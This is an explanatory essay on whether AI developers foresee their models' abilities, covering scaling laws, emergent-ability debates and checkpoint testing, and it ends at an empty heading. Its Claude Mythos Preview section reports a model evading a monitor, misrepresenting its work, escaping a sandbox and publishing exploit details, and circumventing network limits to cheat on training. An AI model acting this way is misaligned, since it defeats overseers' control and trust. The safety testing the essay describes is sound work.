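# Are AI capability surprises real, or only surprises to outsiders?

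## What a capability surprise is and who can be surprised

A capability surprise in artificial intelligence (AI) is an ability, or a level of ability, that an observer thought unlikely before it appeared. The idea applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models by training a network on enormous amounts of text. The models acquire their abilities through training, rather than having engineers program each one, and people learn what a model can do by testing it. The definition includes an observer because an ability that surprises a regulator may not surprise the engineer who watched it develop. Here, an insider is someone with a developer's unpublished information, and an outsider has only public information. Testers with early access to a model fall between the two.

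One of two competing claims about insiders is that developers foresee, or at least know early, what everyone else finds sudden. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, makes a version of this claim, saying that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier ability first exists and when it is announced.

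The rival claim is that developers are surprised by their own models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes the fact that dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected" as a basic problem for regulators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

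The same people can hold both views. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that insight "is not evenly distributed", just after granting that surprises are possible and perhaps likely. So the dispute is mostly about what share of surprises also surprise the companies. That share matters for policy because a rule that makes companies publish what they know can help only with capabilities they already know about.

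### One model from plan to release

A company planning a new model first decides how much computing power to buy. It bases this decision on loss, the model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, which training reduces by adjusting the network. The company trains a series of small models, records the loss of each, and fits a curve to the results. The fitted formula, which relates loss to computing power, data and model size, is called a scaling law. Its simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where L is loss, C is computing power, and the constants a and b come from the small models. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut loss by about 11 percent.

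The extension can work very well. OpenAI forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 percent of the final model's computing power (Bowman, 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). But customers pay for downstream tasks rather than low loss, meaning specific jobs such as writing a working program or summarizing a contract, and a scaling law for loss contains no term for any of these tasks.

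Training on the main body of text then takes weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test long before training ends. In a popular example that Bowman reproduces, researchers repeatedly asked a private version of GPT-4 for instructions to draw a unicorn, and the drawings improved as training went on. He warns that the example may be cherry-picked.

After this stage, the company trains the model further, and its testers try to find out what the resulting model can do. What they find depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training or extra computation they use to bring out an ability. Anderljung and colleagues list several such techniques, including asking a model to think step by step, connecting it to a calculator or search engine, and training it further on examples of one task. A low test score can therefore mean either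 that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not elicit it well.

Employees often start using the model in their own work at about this time. This internal deployment can come before public release or replace it. Partly for that reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities even of unreleased models, though it accepts that they need not share everything. If the company releases the model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders then begin to try things that nobody at the company thought of.

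### Where the knowledge can be missing

People can be unaware of a model's ability at three stages. Before training, the company may be unable to forecast whether the model will manage a given task. Once the model has the ability, the company may not have measured it, either because no one has run the right test on a checkpoint or during internal use, or because the testers' elicitation was too weak to reveal it. Finally, someone at the company may have seen the result but not disclosed it.

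Secrecy can explain why a company did not disclose a forecast or a test result, but not why it never made the forecast or ran the test. Anderljung and colleagues' terms describe the second problem, since "unpredictably" refers to a missing forecast and "undetected" to a missing measurement. They also point out that a general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that testing all of them is nearly impossible, which is a reason to expect missing measurements however hard a company works. More openness would not by itself supply the missing forecasts or measurements, though it might bring in more people to run tests.

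An outsider may fail to forecast an ability because a company kept its scaling data private. The technology then looks unpredictable to the outsider, even though someone with the data did forecast the ability or could have. Anyone who calls an ability unpredictable should therefore say what information the failed forecaster had.

### Kind, level, date and reaction

People also use "surprise" to mean four different things. One is an ability of a kind they had not expected at all. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and Bowman reports that its developers appear to have learned only after training it how well this worked on practical tasks. Several months after the model's broad public release, people discovered that it did better on hard problems when a user asked it to write out its reasoning. Surprises of this type are poorly recorded,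 because people don't write down probabilities for things that haven't occurred to them.

Surprise about *level* or *date* is easier to document. In a contest that began in summer 2021, professional forecasters with access to experts and a cash incentive predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tests over the next four years. By summer 2022, Bowman notes, the actual scores were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. The forecasters' mistake was about level, in that the scores were higher than predicted for 2022, or about date, in that they came more than two years early. Level and date become separate questions when a company chooses when to release a model. An insider may know that a finished model has reached some level, while an outsider who correctly expects that level still has to guess the release date.

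Being surprised by the public's reaction to a model is different from being surprised by its abilities. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works outside the large AI companies, argues in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the response to ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it and people who had already talked to similar chatbots. Failing to predict that response isn't evidence that they misjudged what the model could do, so stories about astonished OpenAI staff that winter can't settle whether developers foresee abilities.

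### Insiders do not share one mind

Asking whether "the company" knew is usually too vague, because companies divide sensitive work into compartments. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive, but that still leaves the employee knowing a good deal less than the chief executive. Kokotajlo expects the divisions to become stricter. In his account of a company with an AI as good as the best human experts at every mental task, only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do.

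Rival companies also keep secrets from each other. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. DeepMind announced a large model called Gopher in December 2021, and Anderljung and colleagues infer from its documentation that the company had developed it a year earlier. For that year, an OpenAI engineer was an outsider with respect to Gopher, even if they had heard rumors about it. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI, while keeping secret its method of training models to reason at length, wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew about it.

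DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees had no inside information about DeepSeek, so they count as outsiders here, and their surprise does not show what DeepSeek's own engineers had predicted.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all then at the AI developer Anthropic, gave the first full statement of the puzzle in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They described a combination they called paradoxical. Loss falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and model size, and lower loss goes with better average performance across many tasks. Yet performance on a particular task can jump without warning.

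Their clearest example is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion got it right 8 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80 percent. Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would earn 25 percent. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60. In a family of Google models that wrote programs, the share of programs that worked rose very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6 to 13 percent when the size roughly doubled.

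Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Loss is an average over all the text a model has to predict. If one word in a million is the answer to a sum, a model that went from hopeless to perfect at sums would lower its overall loss by only a few millionths of a unit, far too little to see on the curve. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while performance on a task that small changes in almost any pattern.

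Besides abruptness, they point out that a model accepts any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody asks. To demonstrate this, they tested a task that they thought no one should give to a language model, predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. Their largest model was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, a larger disparity than COMPAS's ratio of 1.92. The developers had not set out to build a recidivism predictor, and they learned that they had one by trying the task.

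Accuracy on the recidivism task rose with model size, so that experiment shows a gap in measurement and is little evidence of sudden jumps. The arithmetic, exam and programming results do show steep curves, but a steep curve doesn't show that anyone was surprised. Ganguli and colleagues took all three curves from earlier publications and did not compare them with any forecast that a developer had written down beforehand. The curves also rest on a handful of model sizes, and researchers still dispute how much of the apparent suddenness in emergent abilities, those that small models seem to lack and larger ones show, comes from how tests are scored. The paper does establish that a good forecast of loss is not a forecast of abilities. Writing a year later, Bowman compared paying for a large training run to buying a mystery box, because the company can be confident that it will get something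 valuable but much less confident about what that will be.

### What each claim predicts

If developers foresee their models' abilities, they should have dated internal forecasts, written before training, that correctly predicted performance on particular downstream tasks. Insiders should also be more accurate than outsiders when both predict the same result, and users should rarely discover an important ability that the developer missed.

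A weaker version of the claim is that developers don't foresee new capabilities but discover them before the public does. If so, there should be test results from checkpoints or internal deployment that predate the public announcement, sometimes by months, but there need not be any successful forecasts. Government testers with early access should also know nearly as much as the company's own staff.

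If insiders are surprised too, their forecasts should miss in the same direction as everyone else's. New models should sometimes break companies' internal trend lines. Claude Mythos Preview apparently did this, landing about 5.8 points above Anthropic's internal capability trend, according to a figure a reader quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post. People with no special information should also keep discovering important abilities after models are released.

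Some evidence that looks relevant is consistent with all of these accounts. Accurate forecasts of loss don't help decide between them, because nobody in the dispute denies that loss is predictable. A long delay before release doesn't either, since a developer may have been surprised during the first day of testing and then said nothing for six months. An employee's memory of having expected a capability is much weaker evidence than a dated prediction.

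## Scaling experiments: what small models let a developer predict

A developer's earliest chance to foresee an ability comes from the small models it trains to fit a scaling law before the expensive training run. Engineers use the same network design, body of text and rules for enlarging both for all of these models. They give each model several times more computing power than the last, then measure its loss on text that none of the models trained on. They add a constant to the simple formula above and search for the values of a, b and c that bring the curve L(C) = aC^b + c closest to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can guess every next word of a text.

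Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, end with losses of 3.50, 3.09 and 2.76. A curve with c = 1.5 fits them well, since the part of the loss above 1.5 shrinks by about 21 percent at each step. Extending the curve by four more tenfold steps gives a predicted loss of 2.00 for a model with 10,000 times the computing power of the largest small run. OpenAI has made a forecast across the same 10,000-fold increase.

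### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was excluded from the training data. It made this very accurate prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run.

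OpenAI also forecast something closer to an ability, the pass rate on HumanEval. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with tests that check whether a program works, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found an approximate power law, −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k), where E is an average over problems, C is computing power, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts. If the left side of the formula halved with each tenfold increase in computing power, the pass rate would rise to 32, 56 and then 75 percent over a thousandfold increase. OpenAI extrapolated about that far, from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

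OpenAI could only forecast performance on problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which can't be estimated for a model that never passes. The forecasts therefore left out problems that no small model could solve, where a new ability would be most likely to show up. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.

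OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can recognize a good bet even when the bettor happened to lose. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Customers could already use the smaller models in OpenAI's chart, so an insider and an outsider who extrapolated the trend would have made the same mistake.

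Dated internal predictions would show that developers foresaw a model's abilities. These forecasts come close to that, but they cover little of what made GPT-4 news. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI didn't mention the exam in its account of the forecasts. The company said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before training future models.

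### The same progress as a slope and as a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones, and concluded that they could not be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, while those of Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and roughly five times the computing power. A developer who used the threshold from one family of models to predict the other's would have been wrong.

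In one of these cases, insiders misread their own results. When given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers at OpenAI, who had every GPT-3 model to study, suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. But more scale was enough. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance comfortably.

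Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their reasoning starts with a model whose chance of getting each small step right improves smoothly. If a task has n steps, the scorer demands that all of them be right, and errors are independent, then the chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the power n. For a task with 20 steps:

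| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of getting all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 36% |
| 98% | 2 | 67% |

A developer who trains all four models and logs their accuracy per step sees errors fall by half or a little more from one model to the next. Another halving would bring errors to 1 in 100 steps and success to 82 percent, so the developer can forecast the next model's score. If the company releases only the weakest and strongest models, with one score for each, outsiders see a leap from 1 percent to 67 percent. A small test makes the leap look sharper, because a model with a 1 percent success rate will more often than not score zero on 50 questions.

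Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on GPT-3 models, whose scores on adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump. The jump became a steady improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Even the smallest model beat chance under the original strict scoring once they used many more questions. They also found that two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They could do the GPT-3 experiment as outsiders because OpenAI sold access to four sizes of the model, whereas for most other model families only the developers had the outputs.

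Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores stayed flat. But they noted that this didn't predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully refuted the idea of emergence.

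Both camps therefore accept that an underlying measure can improve smoothly while the score on a task jumps. To forecast the jump, a developer has to choose the task beforehand, find a way to give partial credit, and extrapolate very precisely. In the 20-step example, if a developer forecasts 96 percent accuracy per step and is off by one point in either direction, the success rate could range from 36 to 54 percent. Errors in real tasks also aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, and a model that catches and fixes its own mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Their analysis explained curves that already existed, so it is good evidence that a developer could have predicted many of the jumps, but it isn't evidence that any developer did.

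### From loss to a particular test

Giving partial credit does not make every test score predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined how multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five families of models and twelve tests. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose in step with computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the listed wrong answers, the share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the relationship again. A model may triple the probability of the right answer, from 1 to 3 percent, and still fail if the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.5 to 4 percent. To forecast the score,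 a developer must therefore also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined another team's published results and found a usable trend on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On those 18, performance followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. They also compared ten tasks with a second team's results and found that the same test could behave differently. On a common-sense quiz, one team's models showed a clean trend, while the other's scores went up and down. The two teams' implementations differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

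The 39 percent figure is a reason not to assume that a trend exists, but it is a poor estimate of what a well-equipped developer can forecast. Lourie and colleagues used academic teams' data and noted that better measurement might overcome some of the irregularity. A company can train models of more sizes, test them on more questions and record finer scores. It still has to establish a trend separately for each task, and that trend may not hold if the company changes how it trains or tests its models.

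Comparing models at the same loss has revealed a more dependable pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints of models with different sizes, training settings and network designs. Models trained on the same data to the same loss also had closely matching loss on the correct answers to downstream tests, even when comparing Llama with Mamba, which process text in very different ways. Changing the training data shifted the whole relationship, and even removing duplicates from one collection of text shifted it slightly.

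Models with equal loss on the same data thus seem to have roughly equal abilities, but someone has to train and test a model at a given loss to find out what those abilities are. If a planned model will have a lower loss than any before it, there is no tested model to compare it with. A developer can use the pattern to predict what a cheaper model with the same loss as an existing one will do, which is valuable, but that model's abilities will surprise few people. Companies also change their data between generations, so the losses of old and new models aren't directly comparable.

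The pattern has other limits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, and one of their Mamba models did no better than chance on a science test even though its loss followed the curve. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better than smaller ones with identical loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percent on three artificial languages. Those experiments were small, but they are a reason to treat equal abilities at equal loss as an approximation.

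### What private runs are worth

A company's small models are useful for prediction only if its engineers have tuned them well. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a collaboration between Meta and New York University, Lourie, Cho and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. For each size they tried many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it appeared but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

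These searches take little compute by a company's standards, because 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters use as much as one run with a billion. Some universities can run them too. But the results apply to a particular training recipe, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and computing power, so nobody outside the company could have repeated its forecast, even with a thousand tuning runs.

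More runs don't remove the uncertainty about distant forecasts. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples, each with 128 runs at every size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The uncertainty comes mostly from c, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. If c is 1.0 instead of 1.5, the curve in the earlier example still passes within about 0.01 of all three small runs, but the forecast for the large model drops from 2.00 to about 1.88. The researchers advised against choosing between designs by extrapolation alone. They also said that abilities can be "hard to know in advance" even where loss is predictable.

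Outsiders can use test scores from already released models as a partial substitute for private runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes a method that reduces many such scores to a few underlying measures of capability and relates performance on a new task to those measures. The method needs informative scores from a broad set of models, so it is weakest for a new kind of model or a task that every model still fails.

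A newer method gets information from problems that models can't yet solve. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions instead of writing their own. At each word they recorded the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, how that choice ranked among the alternatives, and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the crucial steps a high probability after reading the earlier ones. The researchers combined these measurements to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had held back. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their method averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

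They also tried forecasting during training. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints, they predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. That is a good result for a forecast to a step about eighteen times later, but it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not test forecasts of final accuracy on difficult reasoning problems, and they did not test the method at all on tasks where a model acts as an agent. If a company keeps its checkpoints private, only insiders can make such a forecast, and they would need expert solutions to the task.

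The most ambitious attempt to predict when an ability will appear used much smaller models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to detect that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting values. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Each network first developed a component that retrieves information about the previous word, which gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. A rule based on loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the networks would develop induction, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

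Howe then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new networks. Its intervals contained the right moment for 10 out of 10 networks with one new setup and 9 out of 10 with another. The rule failed under other changes. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning period, so Howe had to switch to a rule that scales with the length of the wait. In an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful in itself, the original signal gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Adding a second signal fixed this. Howe says the work does not establish that the method would work on frontier models. Researchers already knew what precedes induction, but they don't know what precedes most abilities that worry regulators, and a company has only one full-scale run to learn from.

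Chance may also limit how precisely a developer can predict when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that networks trained on four simple tasks gained abilities abruptly, at times that depended on their random starting values. If that holds for large models, even a company with complete records of its small runs could predict only a range of dates for an ability. But larger networks learned the tasks earlier and more often, so chance may matter less at the sizes that companies release.

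A developer's advantage in predicting loss comes almost entirely from its private runs. The mathematics is public, and an outsider with the small-run results and the planned budget could have made OpenAI's forecast. Private runs also give a developer an uneven advantage on tasks it has named in advance, especially those that small models sometimes get right and that allow partial credit, as in the HumanEval forecast. The advantage shrinks when small models always fail or when a trend reverses, as with Word in Context and Hindsight Neglect. Private runs provide no forecast for an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as the recidivism prediction that Ganguli and colleagues tried. If developers published every small-run result, informed outsiders could forecast nearly as well as they do, but both groups would still lack forecasts for many of the abilities that people find most surprising.

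### Predicting reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Recent gains owe much to a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, is scored on each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) credits this stage with models' extended reasoning and their ability to work as agents. It notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for this stage in the reasoning model o3 as in its predecessor, o1, and that methods for predicting the results of reinforcement learning had lagged well behind those for pretraining.

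The team, which included researchers at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the problem. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training with an amount C of computing power, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on mathematics problems and used it to forecast the next 50,000. The results closely followed the forecast. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling.

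The experiments also show why a company's private knowledge matters. Doing one part of the calculation with more numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little computing power did worse than others with a lot. An outsider who knows only how much computing power a company used can't tell which ceiling its model is approaching.

But these forecasts reach much less far than those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues forecast results at twice the computing power, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase or more. The formula applies to one model with fixed training data, and the team fitted it to results on 1,000 problems held back from the model's training collection. Scores on other tests improved along with these results, but the team didn't forecast them, and it left agent tasks for later work. *Scaling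 Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) does extrapolate across model sizes, also in mathematics, from models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, a little more than twice the size of the largest.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested forecasts of performance on problems outside the training set. It fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. One formula assumed that performance would keep rising by the same amount each time computing power doubled, and the other that it would level off. Their predictions diverged only after step 200. The model trained on mathematics followed the steady rise more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and programming leveled off. Scores on individual tests were also less stable than the average. A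 developer with complete records of the first 200 steps would therefore have had little basis for choosing the right formula for either run.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more text also improved faster. A company that can forecast loss may therefore be able to predict something about the finished model before training begins. However, the researchers could not reliably estimate from short runs where performance would level off, because that happens only after very long training.

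Companies may have better formulas that they haven't published. The public evidence suggests that a developer can predict how much the next doubling of reinforcement learning will improve performance on problems like those it already uses, provided the recipe is stable. But reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and many of the abilities that companies now want from this stage involve long tasks with tools, which none of these studies tried to forecast.

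## What developers learn from tests during training

Once the full-scale run is under way, developers can test its checkpoints instead of extrapolating from small models. These tests measure the model's abilities directly, so they can reveal ones that no scaling law covers.

### What a checkpoint test measures

Engineers run the same tasks on successive saved copies of a model and compare the scores. A copy from early in pretraining only continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they put a few solved examples in its prompt or record the probability it gives to the correct answer. Copies from the reinforcement learning stage can use tools and work on a task for hours, which makes the tests more realistic and much more expensive.

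Realistic tests are expensive, so developers may run them on a different version of a model than the cheap tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, describes this in unusual detail. To judge whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests on several checkpoints and reported the highest score. It also had specialists probe the model and ran trials in which people used it to plan laboratory work. These took longer, so Anthropic did them on a single earlier checkpoint and used the automated scores to argue that this checkpoint was about as capable as the final model.

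A model can usually do at least as much as its checkpoint score shows, because tests don't always bring out its full ability. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug in its own software that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) of working memory, even when they could use a million. It fixed the bug and retested the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers of Mythos Preview's hacking skills reported that its results were still improving when it reached their token limit.

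The first versions of the big developers' safety policies based testing intervals on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for them after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for every sixfold increase. These intervals allow long gaps late in a run. Under a fourfold rule, a company could test a model after a quarter of its training and not again until the end. Anthropic now tests more often than that. It ran automated checks of Mythos Preview's behavior regularly during training, and tested continuously through the stages after pretraining.

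Companies publish much less than they measure. Nearly all the scores in the Mythos Preview system card come from the final version of the model, although Anthropic says that trends during training also inform its decisions about risk. It doesn't publish the curves that would show when each ability appeared. Outsiders can therefore learn from a system card that a model has an ability, but seldom how long the company has known about it.

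### Claude Mythos Preview, from training to publication

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer noticing a jump in ability while a model was still in training. According to Anthropic, "early indications" during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, but the company hasn't said which tests gave these indications or when. The indications led Anthropic to change its procedure for internal use. Employees could start using a checkpoint of an earlier model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group looked for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems.

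The group ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. They monitored the model as it handled a week's worth of real requests from employees, and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They also tried to persuade it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the network), but it refused. The group noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and that it sometimes misrepresented its own work. They found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

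The most worrying behavior appeared only afterward. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the experiment. The model developed a multi-step exploit (a way of using software flaws to do something forbidden), gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites, which no one had asked it to do. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

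This surprise was partly about the model's behavior rather than its abilities, but the two are hard to separate here because a less capable model could not have escaped. Anthropic's explanation of what went wrong also applies to tests of ability. The worst behavior was rare and occurred in very long working sessions, which Anthropic's automated tests simulated poorly. Restricting access to a small group made the review safer but less varied than real use. The testers had only a day, so they focused on blatant failures.

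There had been a clue during training. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand records of the new model's attempts at training tasks, and found that the new model occasionally got around network restrictions to download material that would let it cheat. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of attempts and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Anthropic says it had worried about this general kind of cheating but couldn't tell how such behavior would carry over to real use.

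The hacking skills themselves were easier to see. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different" (quoted in Tangermann, *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI*). Graham said this around the time of the launch, so it is a recollection rather than a record from the time of testing. Taken at face value, it is better evidence that the testers discovered the model's abilities early than that they predicted them. They recognized the difference when they got the model, as one would expect if nobody had told them exactly how good it would be.

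They noticed so quickly because Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to results reported by Claw Times. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in a standard hacking set on every attempt.

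A perfect score shows that a test is too easy. When Anthropic released its results for Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough for the model, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Their team at Anthropic therefore had it look for unknown flaws in real software and build exploits for them. Two harder tests followed within weeks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code through 21 of 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, which no other model did even once with the same setup. On ExploitGym, it successfully exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

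In February, the staff could see a large difference but could not measure it precisely. They still knew more than any outsider, because outsiders didn't know the model existed. The public first learned of it in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft launch text in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. It published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after wider internal use began, and gave access only to selected organizations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

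Anthropic also says it didn't set out to make the model good at hacking. In a passage quoted by Claw Times, it wrote that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is evidence that nobody targeted these abilities. But finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as writing and fixing software, so a company that trains a model to program better and work longer unaided can expect it to get better at hacking too. It is harder to know how much better it will get, and none of Anthropic's publications about the model include a prediction of its hacking scores written before training.

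### An index that puts every model on one scale

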